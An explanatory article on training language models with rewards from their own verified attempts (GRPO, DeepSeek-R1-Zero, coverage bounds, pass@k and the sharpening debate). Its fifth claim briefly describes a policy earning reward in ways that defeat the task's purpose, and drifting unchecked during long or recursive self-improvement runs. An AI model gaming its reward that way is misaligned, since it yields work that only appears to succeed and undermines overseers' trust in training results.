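# Self-generated exploration on top of foundation models as a route to general AI

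## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Self-generated exploration is a way of training an AI model on the results of its own attempts at problems. It starts with a foundation model, a large model already trained on a broad mass of human text or other data. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check picks out the attempts that worked, and further training makes similar attempts more likely. Some researchers think that running this loop for long enough, over a wide enough range of problems, will lead to general AI, meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work and eventually pass them.

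*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), states nearly the whole proposal. Foundation models learn from fixed collections of text scraped from the internet, and good text may soon run out. Hughes and colleagues argue that to go beyond what people have written, a system must therefore produce new knowledge and test it against some source of evidence. They call a system open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. The output is novel if there is always later output that is harder to predict, and learnable if studying more of the past output always makes later output easier to predict. Television static is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned its statistics has nothing further to learn. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is open-ended, but only within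 one board game whose rules keep the search manageable. Outside games, Hughes and colleagues want the foundation model to narrow the search, since a model trained on so much human writing also captures what people find interesting.

An earlier paper, *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), made the stronger claim that intelligence keeps growing more general if and only if open-ended exploration drives it. The paper distinguishes exploring within one environment for better solutions from exploring across environments for a continuing supply of new things to learn. The best-established training methods explore only solutions to problems that people have chosen.

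### What pretraining gives a model

Developers begin by pretraining a model. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* describes pretraining as imitation learning, in which the model learns to behave like the people who wrote its training text.

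Pretraining produces a base model. Given a problem, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Each complete run is an attempt, which papers usually call a rollout. A policy is the model viewed as a way of choosing what to write, with a probability for each possible output. Because the draws are random, the same policy can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next.

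Reinforcement learning exploits that variation by rewarding some attempts and making them more likely. But it needs a success to reward, and random guessing almost never produces one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible answers that are just 20 tokens long. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that uniform random sampling would eventually produce a correct line of reasoning, but only after more tries than is computationally feasible. By contrast, the base models they tested produced correct answers to hard problems within 128 or 1,024 tries.

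Even a policy that is much better than random can succeed too rarely to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 percent, a batch of 16 attempts includes a success about 15 percent of the time, which is enough to learn from. If p is one in a million, a learner would need about 60,000 such batches to expect a single success.

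### One step of training

The standard form of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. In mathematics the verifier typically compares the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the code against tests, so nobody has to grade the intermediate reasoning. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training aims to raise the average reward over a collection of problems.

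Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common way to turn those ones and zeros into changes in the model. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026), from November 2026, still describes it as widely adopted, though researchers have proposed many refinements. The method it grew out of, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, often about as large as the policy itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each with the group's average:

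score = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. An attempt's score is its difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation, so a success scores 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a failure scores −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

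| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of a success | Score of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A lone success gets the strongest push of all. This suits exploration, since an unusual attempt that works is the one most worth repeating.

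Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in successful attempts more probable and tokens in failed ones less probable, in proportion to the scores. To prevent abrupt changes, a clipping rule removes the benefit of moving an attempt's probability too far from what it was when the model sampled it, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. Credit assignment is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a wrong turn that the model later corrected is rewarded as much as the correction.

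If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, as in the formula in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026). Every score is then exactly zero, and the group provides no reward signal. The same happens when all eight succeed. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) reports that all-failed groups are very common early in training, while the policy is weak, and that all-correct groups become more common as it improves. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem is worst in subjects or styles of reasoning that the model has not met before, which is a difficulty for a method meant to explore new areas. Training on easier problems may change the policy enough for it to solve a problem it currently can't, but GRPO can reinforce a success only after one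 appears in a sample.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early demonstration came in January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The reward followed fixed rules that gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

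The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised that to 86.7 percent. The model's written reasoning grew steadily longer during training, although the training did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Its reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company also used examples that people had helped to edit and added further rounds of training.

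DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have absorbed some of its reasoning from them during pretraining rather than discovering it for itself. To check this, the company trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models. After roughly 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3 percent on the same examination, against 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-following version. Reasoning absorbed from OpenAI's models therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though Qwen2-Math-7B still scored far below the 77.9 percent that DeepSeek-AI's own model reached.

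People also supplied nearly everything in the training besides the model's attempts. The problems DeepSeek-AI lists for its reasoning training include 26,000 mathematics questions from examinations and competitions, 17,000 competitive programming tasks and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Only the logic puzzles were partly machine-made. The company left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them.

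### Imitation, distillation and exploration

Several training methods feed a model text containing solved problems, but they differ in where the problems and solutions come from.

| Method | Source of the problems | Source of the attempts | Use of the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | People | People | The model copies them |
| Distillation | Usually people | A stronger model | The model copies them |
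| RLVR on human-written problems | People | The model itself | Successes become likelier, failures less likely |
| Self-generated exploration in full | The model itself | The model itself | Successes become likelier, failures less likely |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero belongs in the third row. It explored solutions to problems that it had no part in choosing.

These methods overlap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that distillation becomes self-improvement when the teacher and student are the same model. Its example is STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes out reasoning, keeps the versions that reach the right answer, trains on them and repeats the process. STaR discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. In experiments on a small model, *DeepSeekMath* found that training on correct attempts from the current policy worked much better than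 training on correct attempts from the frozen starting model. Most of the gap appeared late in the run, when the current policy had moved further from the starting model. GRPO, which also penalised failures, did better still.

When a stronger model exists, learning from its outputs often works better than exploration. DeepSeek-AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size and family, trained instead on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6 percent. A small model that reasons well may therefore have learned to do so from a stronger model rather than through its own exploration. The case for exploration is strongest for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to learn from, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Absolute Zero*.

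### The five claims

The proposal can lead to general AI only if considerably more is true than DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed. It depends on five claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. The base model makes good attempts likely enough to find. Groups in GRPO are small (16 attempts for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*), so successes cannot be very rare. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how little pretraining is enough. They took a model with one billion parameters that had seen only 4 billion tokens and solved about 2 percent of a set of grade-school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised that to about 18 percent. Some runs from such early starting points never improved, however, and on competition-level problems the gains were weaker. DeepSeek-AI had similar trouble with the first, smaller models it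 tried, which made no meaningful progress on the AIME.

2. Training on attempts gives the model abilities it did not have in practice. The words "in practice" matter, because any policy that gives every token some probability will solve anything eventually. The rival explanation is sharpening, where training merely makes reliable what the model already got right now and then. Researchers tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their reward-trained versions once k reached the tens or hundreds, which points to sharpening. Bansal and colleagues saw pass@32 rise when they trained base models directly, and fall during reinforcement learning that followed a stage of imitation. This claim also pulls against the first: the more often a base model already succeeds, the easier the training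 and the less there is to add.

3. The model can supply the problems and the grading. RLVR usually draws its tasks from a set that people have put together, as *Explorer-Zero* (2026) observes. If this claim fails, the method still yields strong problem-solvers, but only as fast as people can write problems and checkers. Even Absolute Zero, in which one model both sets programming tasks and solves them, leaves the checking to a program that runs the code.

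4. The gains spread to tasks without checkable answers. Much of what people want from a general system, such as good advice or a well-judged essay, has no reference answer to match. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests, it won 24.7 percent of comparisons, while the final DeepSeek-R1, with its broader training, won 87.6 percent. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that reasoning models still use large amounts of training on human preferences alongside RLVR.

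5. The process can run for many rounds without stalling or going wrong. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world. New abilities began to level off after about a month of training, as the agent ran up against the limits of its tasks and of its own network. A run can also go wrong while its scores keep climbing, if the policy finds ways to earn reward that defeat the purpose of the task or if its behaviour drifts in ways that no reward measures. Both dangers matter more the longer a run goes on without people checking it, and most of all in recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

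## How a pretrained model narrows the search

The first of the five claims depends on how long a learner must wait for a good answer to reinforce. A 50-token answer written with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is one of about 10^235 possibilities, far too many to search at random. But if a base model answers correctly once in 1,000 tries, about 3,000 samples give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The number of samples needed depends only on how much probability the base model gives to good answers, which researchers call its coverage, and not on how many answers are possible.

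### Coverage and the cost of sampling

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define coverage by comparing the base model with the best policy that training could aim for. Training usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, so they take the best policy to be the one that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the base model)

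The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets how heavily a departure counts. The coverage coefficient is

C_cov = the largest value, over all prompts and answers, of (probability under the best policy ÷ probability under the base model)

If the best policy gives an answer 90 percent of the time and the base model gives it 0.1 percent of the time, the ratio for that answer is 900. A large coefficient means poor coverage, because the coefficient is roughly the number of answers a learner must sample from the base model to get a good one.

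Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner needs at least on the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

samples to find a near-optimal policy. R_max is the largest possible reward, exp is the exponential function, and min picks the smaller of the two quantities. The exponential is a ceiling on C_cov. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1, which means that no answer's probability can grow by a factor of more than exp(R_max/β).

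With a maximum reward of 1 and β at 0.1, the ceiling is e^10, or about 22,000. Finding a correct answer can still take far more samples than that. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.1 the best policy raises that only to about 1 in 45,000, because beyond that point the penalty for departing from the base model outweighs the extra reward. A learner that never finds the answer is therefore already close to optimal. β has to fall to about 0.04 before the best policy gives the answer reliably. The ceiling is then e^25, about 72 billion, and C_cov is about a billion.

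The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden answer that earns a high reward and has a low probability under the base model. A learner can sample until the answer appears, which takes about C_cov draws. It can instead search for parameter settings that make the answer likely, but the work required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The only other option is to check a large fraction of all possible answers.

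*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) cites this bound, among other findings, to argue that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens search in regions the base model already reaches. The theorem alone supports a weaker claim, because it covers only one prompt and so gives the learner no easier problems to work up from. Real training sets contain many such problems.

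### Why checks can be cheaper than samples

Sampling an answer takes computing time, and checking it may take far more resources if it requires a laboratory experiment or an hour of an expert's attention. Foster and colleagues count samples and checks separately and find that coverage limits only the sampling.

In this setting, a list of d numbers, called features, describes each answer. The difference in reward between two answers is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, so the learner has only d weights to find. A well-chosen check narrows down these weights, so the learner also learns about every other answer, including answers the model has never produced. The number of checks needed therefore depends on d, not on how rare the good answers are. But once the learner has worked out what the right answer looks like, it must still sample from the model to get it.

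A method that checks whatever its current policy happens to produce wastes this advantage and can pay the price of poor coverage in checks as well. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that avoids this in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and compares the features of each pair with those it has already collected. It asks for rewards only when a pair differs enough from the collection. The collection, or spanner, stays small however many pairs the algorithm draws.
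2. It estimates the weights from the rewards so far. It then draws more answers from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward, ignoring predictions about answers unlike anything in the collection. It checks the answer it kept alongside an ordinary sample from the base model, updates its estimate and repeats.

The number of checks grows roughly with the square of d, regardless of coverage. The number of samples grows in proportion to C_cov, which matches the lower bound's dependence on coverage. Poor coverage still increases sampling after training, because the trained policy filters draws from the base model in the same way and may need on the order of C_cov draws to produce one answer.

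These guarantees hold for a simplified model whose features stay frozen, as if training changed only the last layer of a network. They also require that such a model can express the best policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning on language models can change the features too. Foster and colleagues call the extension to nonlinear models perhaps the most important question they leave open.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on real models. The features were a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes an answer. From a large pool of answers, the method repeatedly picks the one least like those already picked, and sends only the picked answers to the verifier. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this made checking over 50 percent more efficient on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming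 set and a number puzzle. It saved no computing, since the model still had to generate the whole pool. The paper also tested adding a novelty bonus to the reward in GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well on the 2024 AIME with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256.

### Checking each step

Another way to find rare answers is to check them step by step. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all ten right in one out of 2^10 = 1,024 attempts on average. If a checker can tell after each step whether it was right, the model only has to repeat the step that failed. It then needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 single-step tries in all, instead of about 1,024 attempts at the whole solution.

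*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a general version for a linear model in which each problem has one correct answer. For answers of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, training that rewards only complete answers can need a number of checks that grows like k^N. With a reward after every token, the number grows like N × k, even if the base model is no better than random. For the 50-token answer above, that is 2.5 million checks instead of 10^235. Good checks on each step can therefore do much of the narrowing that pretraining does.

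In the same analysis, the effect of training depends on how likely the base model already is to solve a problem. If it has a reasonable chance, rewards for complete answers raise that chance efficiently, but if it does no better than random guessing, the amount of training needed can become exponential. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu saw a similar pattern when they compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 competition problems. Post-training had raised the probability of a correct answer on much of the set, but on the hardest problems the estimated probability was zero for both models.

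Foster and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes get the benefit of step-by-step search without a step checker. Their algorithm for this case works backwards from the last step and learns to predict how promising each partial answer is. The amount of work it requires depends on the largest ratio at any single step, which can be 2 when the ratio for a whole answer of H steps is 2^H. The result also assumes that the best policy has a simple linear form at every step.

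Good step checks are hard to find outside such idealised settings. The checker in the 50-token example has to recognise the beginning of the right answer, which is almost the same as having the answer. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the usual trade-off: rewards for final answers are reliable but sparse, while rewards for steps are more frequent but usually come from a trained model, which can be biased and which a policy can learn to exploit.

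An imperfect checker can still greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose that in the ten-step example it accepts every right step but also one wrong step in ten. About 91 percent of accepted steps are then right, and all ten are right in about 39 percent of runs. A run takes about 18 tries, so if a final check catches the bad runs, the model needs about 47 tries per correct solution, still far below 1,024. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are random and that training does not teach the model to exploit them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that several researchers have found weaknesses in greedy search guided by step rewards, which keeps only the best-looking partial answers. A search that can return to an earlier step can recover from mistakes.

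### Robots and video games

Robotics researchers were using foundation models to narrow the search before reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 appeared. A robot arm that starts with random movements may never open a door, and every attempt takes time. *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used pretrained models to suggest a learning robot's next action, estimate whether it was getting closer to the goal, and detect whether it had succeeded.

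On the real arm, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, wrote short control programs out of ready-made movements such as grasping and rotating. It also judged success from the final camera image. A second model, trained on large datasets, estimated how close the current image was to an image of the goal. The arm followed the programs for its first ten attempts, then increasingly used its own policy. It trained for an hour on each task except picking and placing, which got 30 minutes. Ye and colleagues then ran ten trials per task.

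| Task | Success of GPT-4V's program alone | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 30% | 100% |
| Open a door | 10% | 90% |
| Water plants | 30% | 80% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 20% | 90% |
| Play golf | 20% | 70% |
| Average | 22% | 86% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards scored zero on all five tasks. On the door task, even a poor starting policy was good enough to learn from. GPT-4V's program tended to pull before it had gripped the handle, and it worked only one time in ten. At that rate, ten attempts have about a 65 percent chance of including a success. The trained policy learned to grip the handle first.

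In simulation, the method reached full success on seven of eight tasks within 100,000 frames, or about an hour of training. It beat methods that had hand-designed rewards and a million frames. But the simulated robot had more help than that comparison suggests. Ye and colleagues used the simulator's own record of success instead of GPT-4V, which often misjudged simulated images, and they tuned the video model that suggested movements on ten example videos per task.

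Later tests showed that a model can have good coverage of plans but poor coverage of the movements needed to carry them out. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play seven Atari games in which points are rare, without training it on the games. In Freeway, where the player mostly has to keep moving up across a road, GPT-4o scored 21. Rainbow, an established learning program, scored 8 after 250,000 steps of practice, and people average about 30. But in Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o scored nothing, because it identified the key it needed to fetch but repeatedly mistimed its jumps. Sasso and colleagues call this a "knowing–doing gap".

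They also tested how systematically GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models search a five-by-five grid. The models reached a visible goal in at least 95 percent of episodes. When the goal was hidden, success ranged from 27 to 86 percent depending on the model and the prompt, and the models often revisited squares. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

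Sasso and colleagues then combined the two approaches by letting a vision-language model occasionally take control of a learning agent. In Freeway, the agent learned much faster than it did alone, and faster than with a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. They chose Freeway because the model's strategy was already right and the controls were simple, and they present the result as a best case. Other researchers use foundation models to pick goals that seem interesting, and leave the movements to another system.

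### When the right answer looks implausible

A base model gets its coverage from its training data. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage. Its coverage profile is the share of answers in the data whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability in the data. When that share is small, sampling on the order of N answers and keeping the best works well. The paper proves that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even when the usual measure of prediction error is poor, because that error tends to grow with the length of the answer, while coverage need not get worse. In one experiment, prediction error kept falling while coverage got worse, so the base model that predicts text best is not always the best starting point for exploration.

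The theory assumes that good answers to the task already appear reasonably often in the data. The first claim is hardest to defend when the correct answer is unlike anything people have written, because the base model gives such an answer a low probability. Some researchers go further and argue that human text steers the search away from such answers.

Checking each step stops small difficulties from multiplying, but it does not make an unlikely step any likelier. If nine steps in the ten-step example still succeed half the time but the other, a correct but strange-looking move, has a probability of one in a million, the whole solution appears once in 512 million tries. Step checks reduce the total to about 1,000,018 tries, nearly all of them spent on the strange move.

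In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how rare a target can be before training fails to find it. They rewarded models for producing one exact string, a film quotation about a box of chocolates, and measured how often each model produced it in 10,000 samples before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After pass-or-fail rewards |
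|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, learned nothing from the rewards alone. Clay and colleagues also tried training it to imitate the quotation first, until it produced the quotation 43 percent of the time. The same rewards then raised that rate to 100 percent, so the model's size had not prevented it from learning.

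Rewarding Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the target, measured in edits, brought it to nearly 50 percent instead of 10. The effect was larger on a 2025 AIME problem that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in about 4 percent of attempts. Pass-or-fail rewards raised that rate to 10 percent, while rewards for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92 percent. Some of the new solutions took different routes from the reference solution. But the five intermediate results came from a known solution, which nobody has for an open problem. When Clay and colleagues first trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer, it later learned some of the intermediate results but never gave that answer under either kind of reward.

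The starting rate alone does not determine what a model will learn. A rate of about 4 percent was enough to learn the quotation under pass-or-fail rewards, but not the AIME problem.

A model can also be unlikely to produce an answer even when every part of it is familiar. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but when problems mixed the two in sequences of two to four steps, none of the models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, two of the three still solved none.

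The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose from zero to 48 percent. Qu found in the training records that, before training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. These few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough, because what the model learned on those problems carried over to the rest. This can't happen in the worst case that Foster and colleagues analyse, because it has only one prompt.

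A few worked examples helped the other two. After seeing 100 mixed sequences, Qwen3-1.7B solved test problems in 6 percent of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45 percent. The models did not need to master each part separately. Some versions had been trained on only the first operation in isolation, while the second appeared only within 300 mixed examples. These versions almost always failed at the second operation by itself, yet they solved complete problems in 0.1 to 0.5 percent of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 17 and 40 percent.

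## Whether reward training adds abilities the base model lacked

The second of the five claims is that training on attempts gives a model new abilities, rather than only sharpening those it already had. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. It measures how dependable the model is at k = 1 and how much it can solve at all when k is large.

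A model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt can be far lower than its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. If each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, 256 attempts include at least one success about 92 percent of the time, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.08.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
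| 10% | 81% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | about 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Changing k can therefore reverse which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90 percent but lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 percent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

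A single batch of k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 256 attempts, pass@128 is about 75 percent.

### Three meanings of "new"

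When someone says that training gave a model a new ability, they may mean that the right answer had zero probability before training, that it was too rare to find with any practical number of samples, or that it was merely uncommon.

Later papers cite *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) for the argument that a model trained only on its own samples never meets an output outside its support, the set of outputs to which it gives some probability, and so can never reinforce one. The argument is sound but rules out almost nothing, because, as Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every token some probability, which puts every finite answer inside the support. Sampling software can cut a probability to exactly zero by discarding unlikely tokens, but anyone can change that setting.

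Whether an answer is within practical reach depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if the model's chance of solving it is above a set threshold. Training can move an answer from far below the threshold to above it without changing the support. The threshold is hard to test because a run of failures never proves that the chance is zero. After 256 failures on one problem, a success rate of 1.2 percent is still consistent with the result at the 95 percent confidence level.

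Reward training is useful when it makes a model reliably produce an answer it previously found in only a few percent of attempts. For the route to general AI, the important question is whether training can also produce answers the base model would not find in any practical number of attempts. If it can't, progress stops once the model reliably solves every problem it used to solve occasionally.

### Base models catch up when they get many tries

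Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening in April 2025. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO on school and competition mathematics. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models solved more at k = 1, but the base models solved more at large k. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at k = 128. The same crossover appeared on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images, in tests that started from models already trained to follow instructions.

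Lucky guesses can't explain the programming result, since a program has to pass every test, but they might explain the mathematics results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a grade-school set, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess. Among the successes they could judge, they found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six and four of the trained model's six.

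These checks are small, and some of the reasoning contains errors. In one answer that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning, the base model reaches 73 through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It uses 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is right, but a strict check of each step would reject the answer.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems on AIME 2024, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own most likely answers. This suggests that the base model already had the reasoning, at least for those two problems.

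Longer training reduced coverage further. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent over 450 steps, while pass@256 on 821 unseen problems fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent in the first 150 steps and to 63.9 by the end. Early in training, then, the change can be too small to matter. Coverage also does not always shrink. Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1 percent.

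Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a clear case in which the base model could already produce the correct answers, but not reliably. They picked 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, and got right after reward training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and about 24 percent of its individual samples on these problems were correct.

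Some of the early improvement in their experiments came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. With another small Qwen model, Du and colleagues identified internal features that training had strengthened, most of them tied to formatting, and added them artificially to the untrained model. Its score rose from 5 to 19 percent under a grader that required the right answer format, about the same as the trained model's score, but its accuracy changed only modestly when the grader ignored format. Another 2,000 steps of ordinary training did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy from 30 to 41 percent with format ignored.

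### Gains and losses in ProRL

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the most cited evidence that reward training does add abilities. Nvidia researchers published it in May 2025, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They used a modified GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a newer version of the model so that the penalty would not tie it to its starting point. They reported that the trained model solved puzzles on which the starting model did badly even with many samples.

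Wu and colleagues then tested ProRL's models on 3,404 questions, using between 1,024 and 16,384 tries per question for most tests. Four of their paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The second version of the model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Every other trained model in their main comparison also lost more questions than it gained, though some differences were tiny.

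Individual puzzles show both effects. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success at the first try from 12 to 96 percent, but both models reached 100 percent with 2,048 tries, so training sharpened an ability the base model already had. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model still led at the largest number of tries tested. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28 percent and the base model 4 percent with one try, but with 1,024 tries the trained model scored 30 percent and the base model 40 percent.

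ProRL's claim therefore holds for selected tasks, though the overall count still goes against it. But very large numbers of tries inflate the scores of models that guess widely. Wu and colleagues report that the starting model solved 93.3 percent of AIME 2024 with 8,192 tries per problem, against 83.3 percent for the first version of ProRL. Random guessing from 0 to 999 would solve nearly every problem with that many tries, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence about reasoning. Guessing may also explain some of the 175 losses, although 113 were outside mathematics.

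### From no successes to reliable ones

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose problems on which the starting model had no visible success for training to sharpen. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in any model's training data. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given run of colours.

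Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles at pass@128. If that means 128 tries at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Training with pass-or-fail rewards did not improve the model, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same puzzle, and every attempt failed.

Sun and colleagues got past this in two stages. For about 100 steps, they gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, and almost no program passed every test. They then switched to the strict reward. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a 0.1 percent success rate would produce at least one success in about half the steps. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for roughly 450 steps, then rose abruptly to about 100 percent on unseen puzzles of the same kind.

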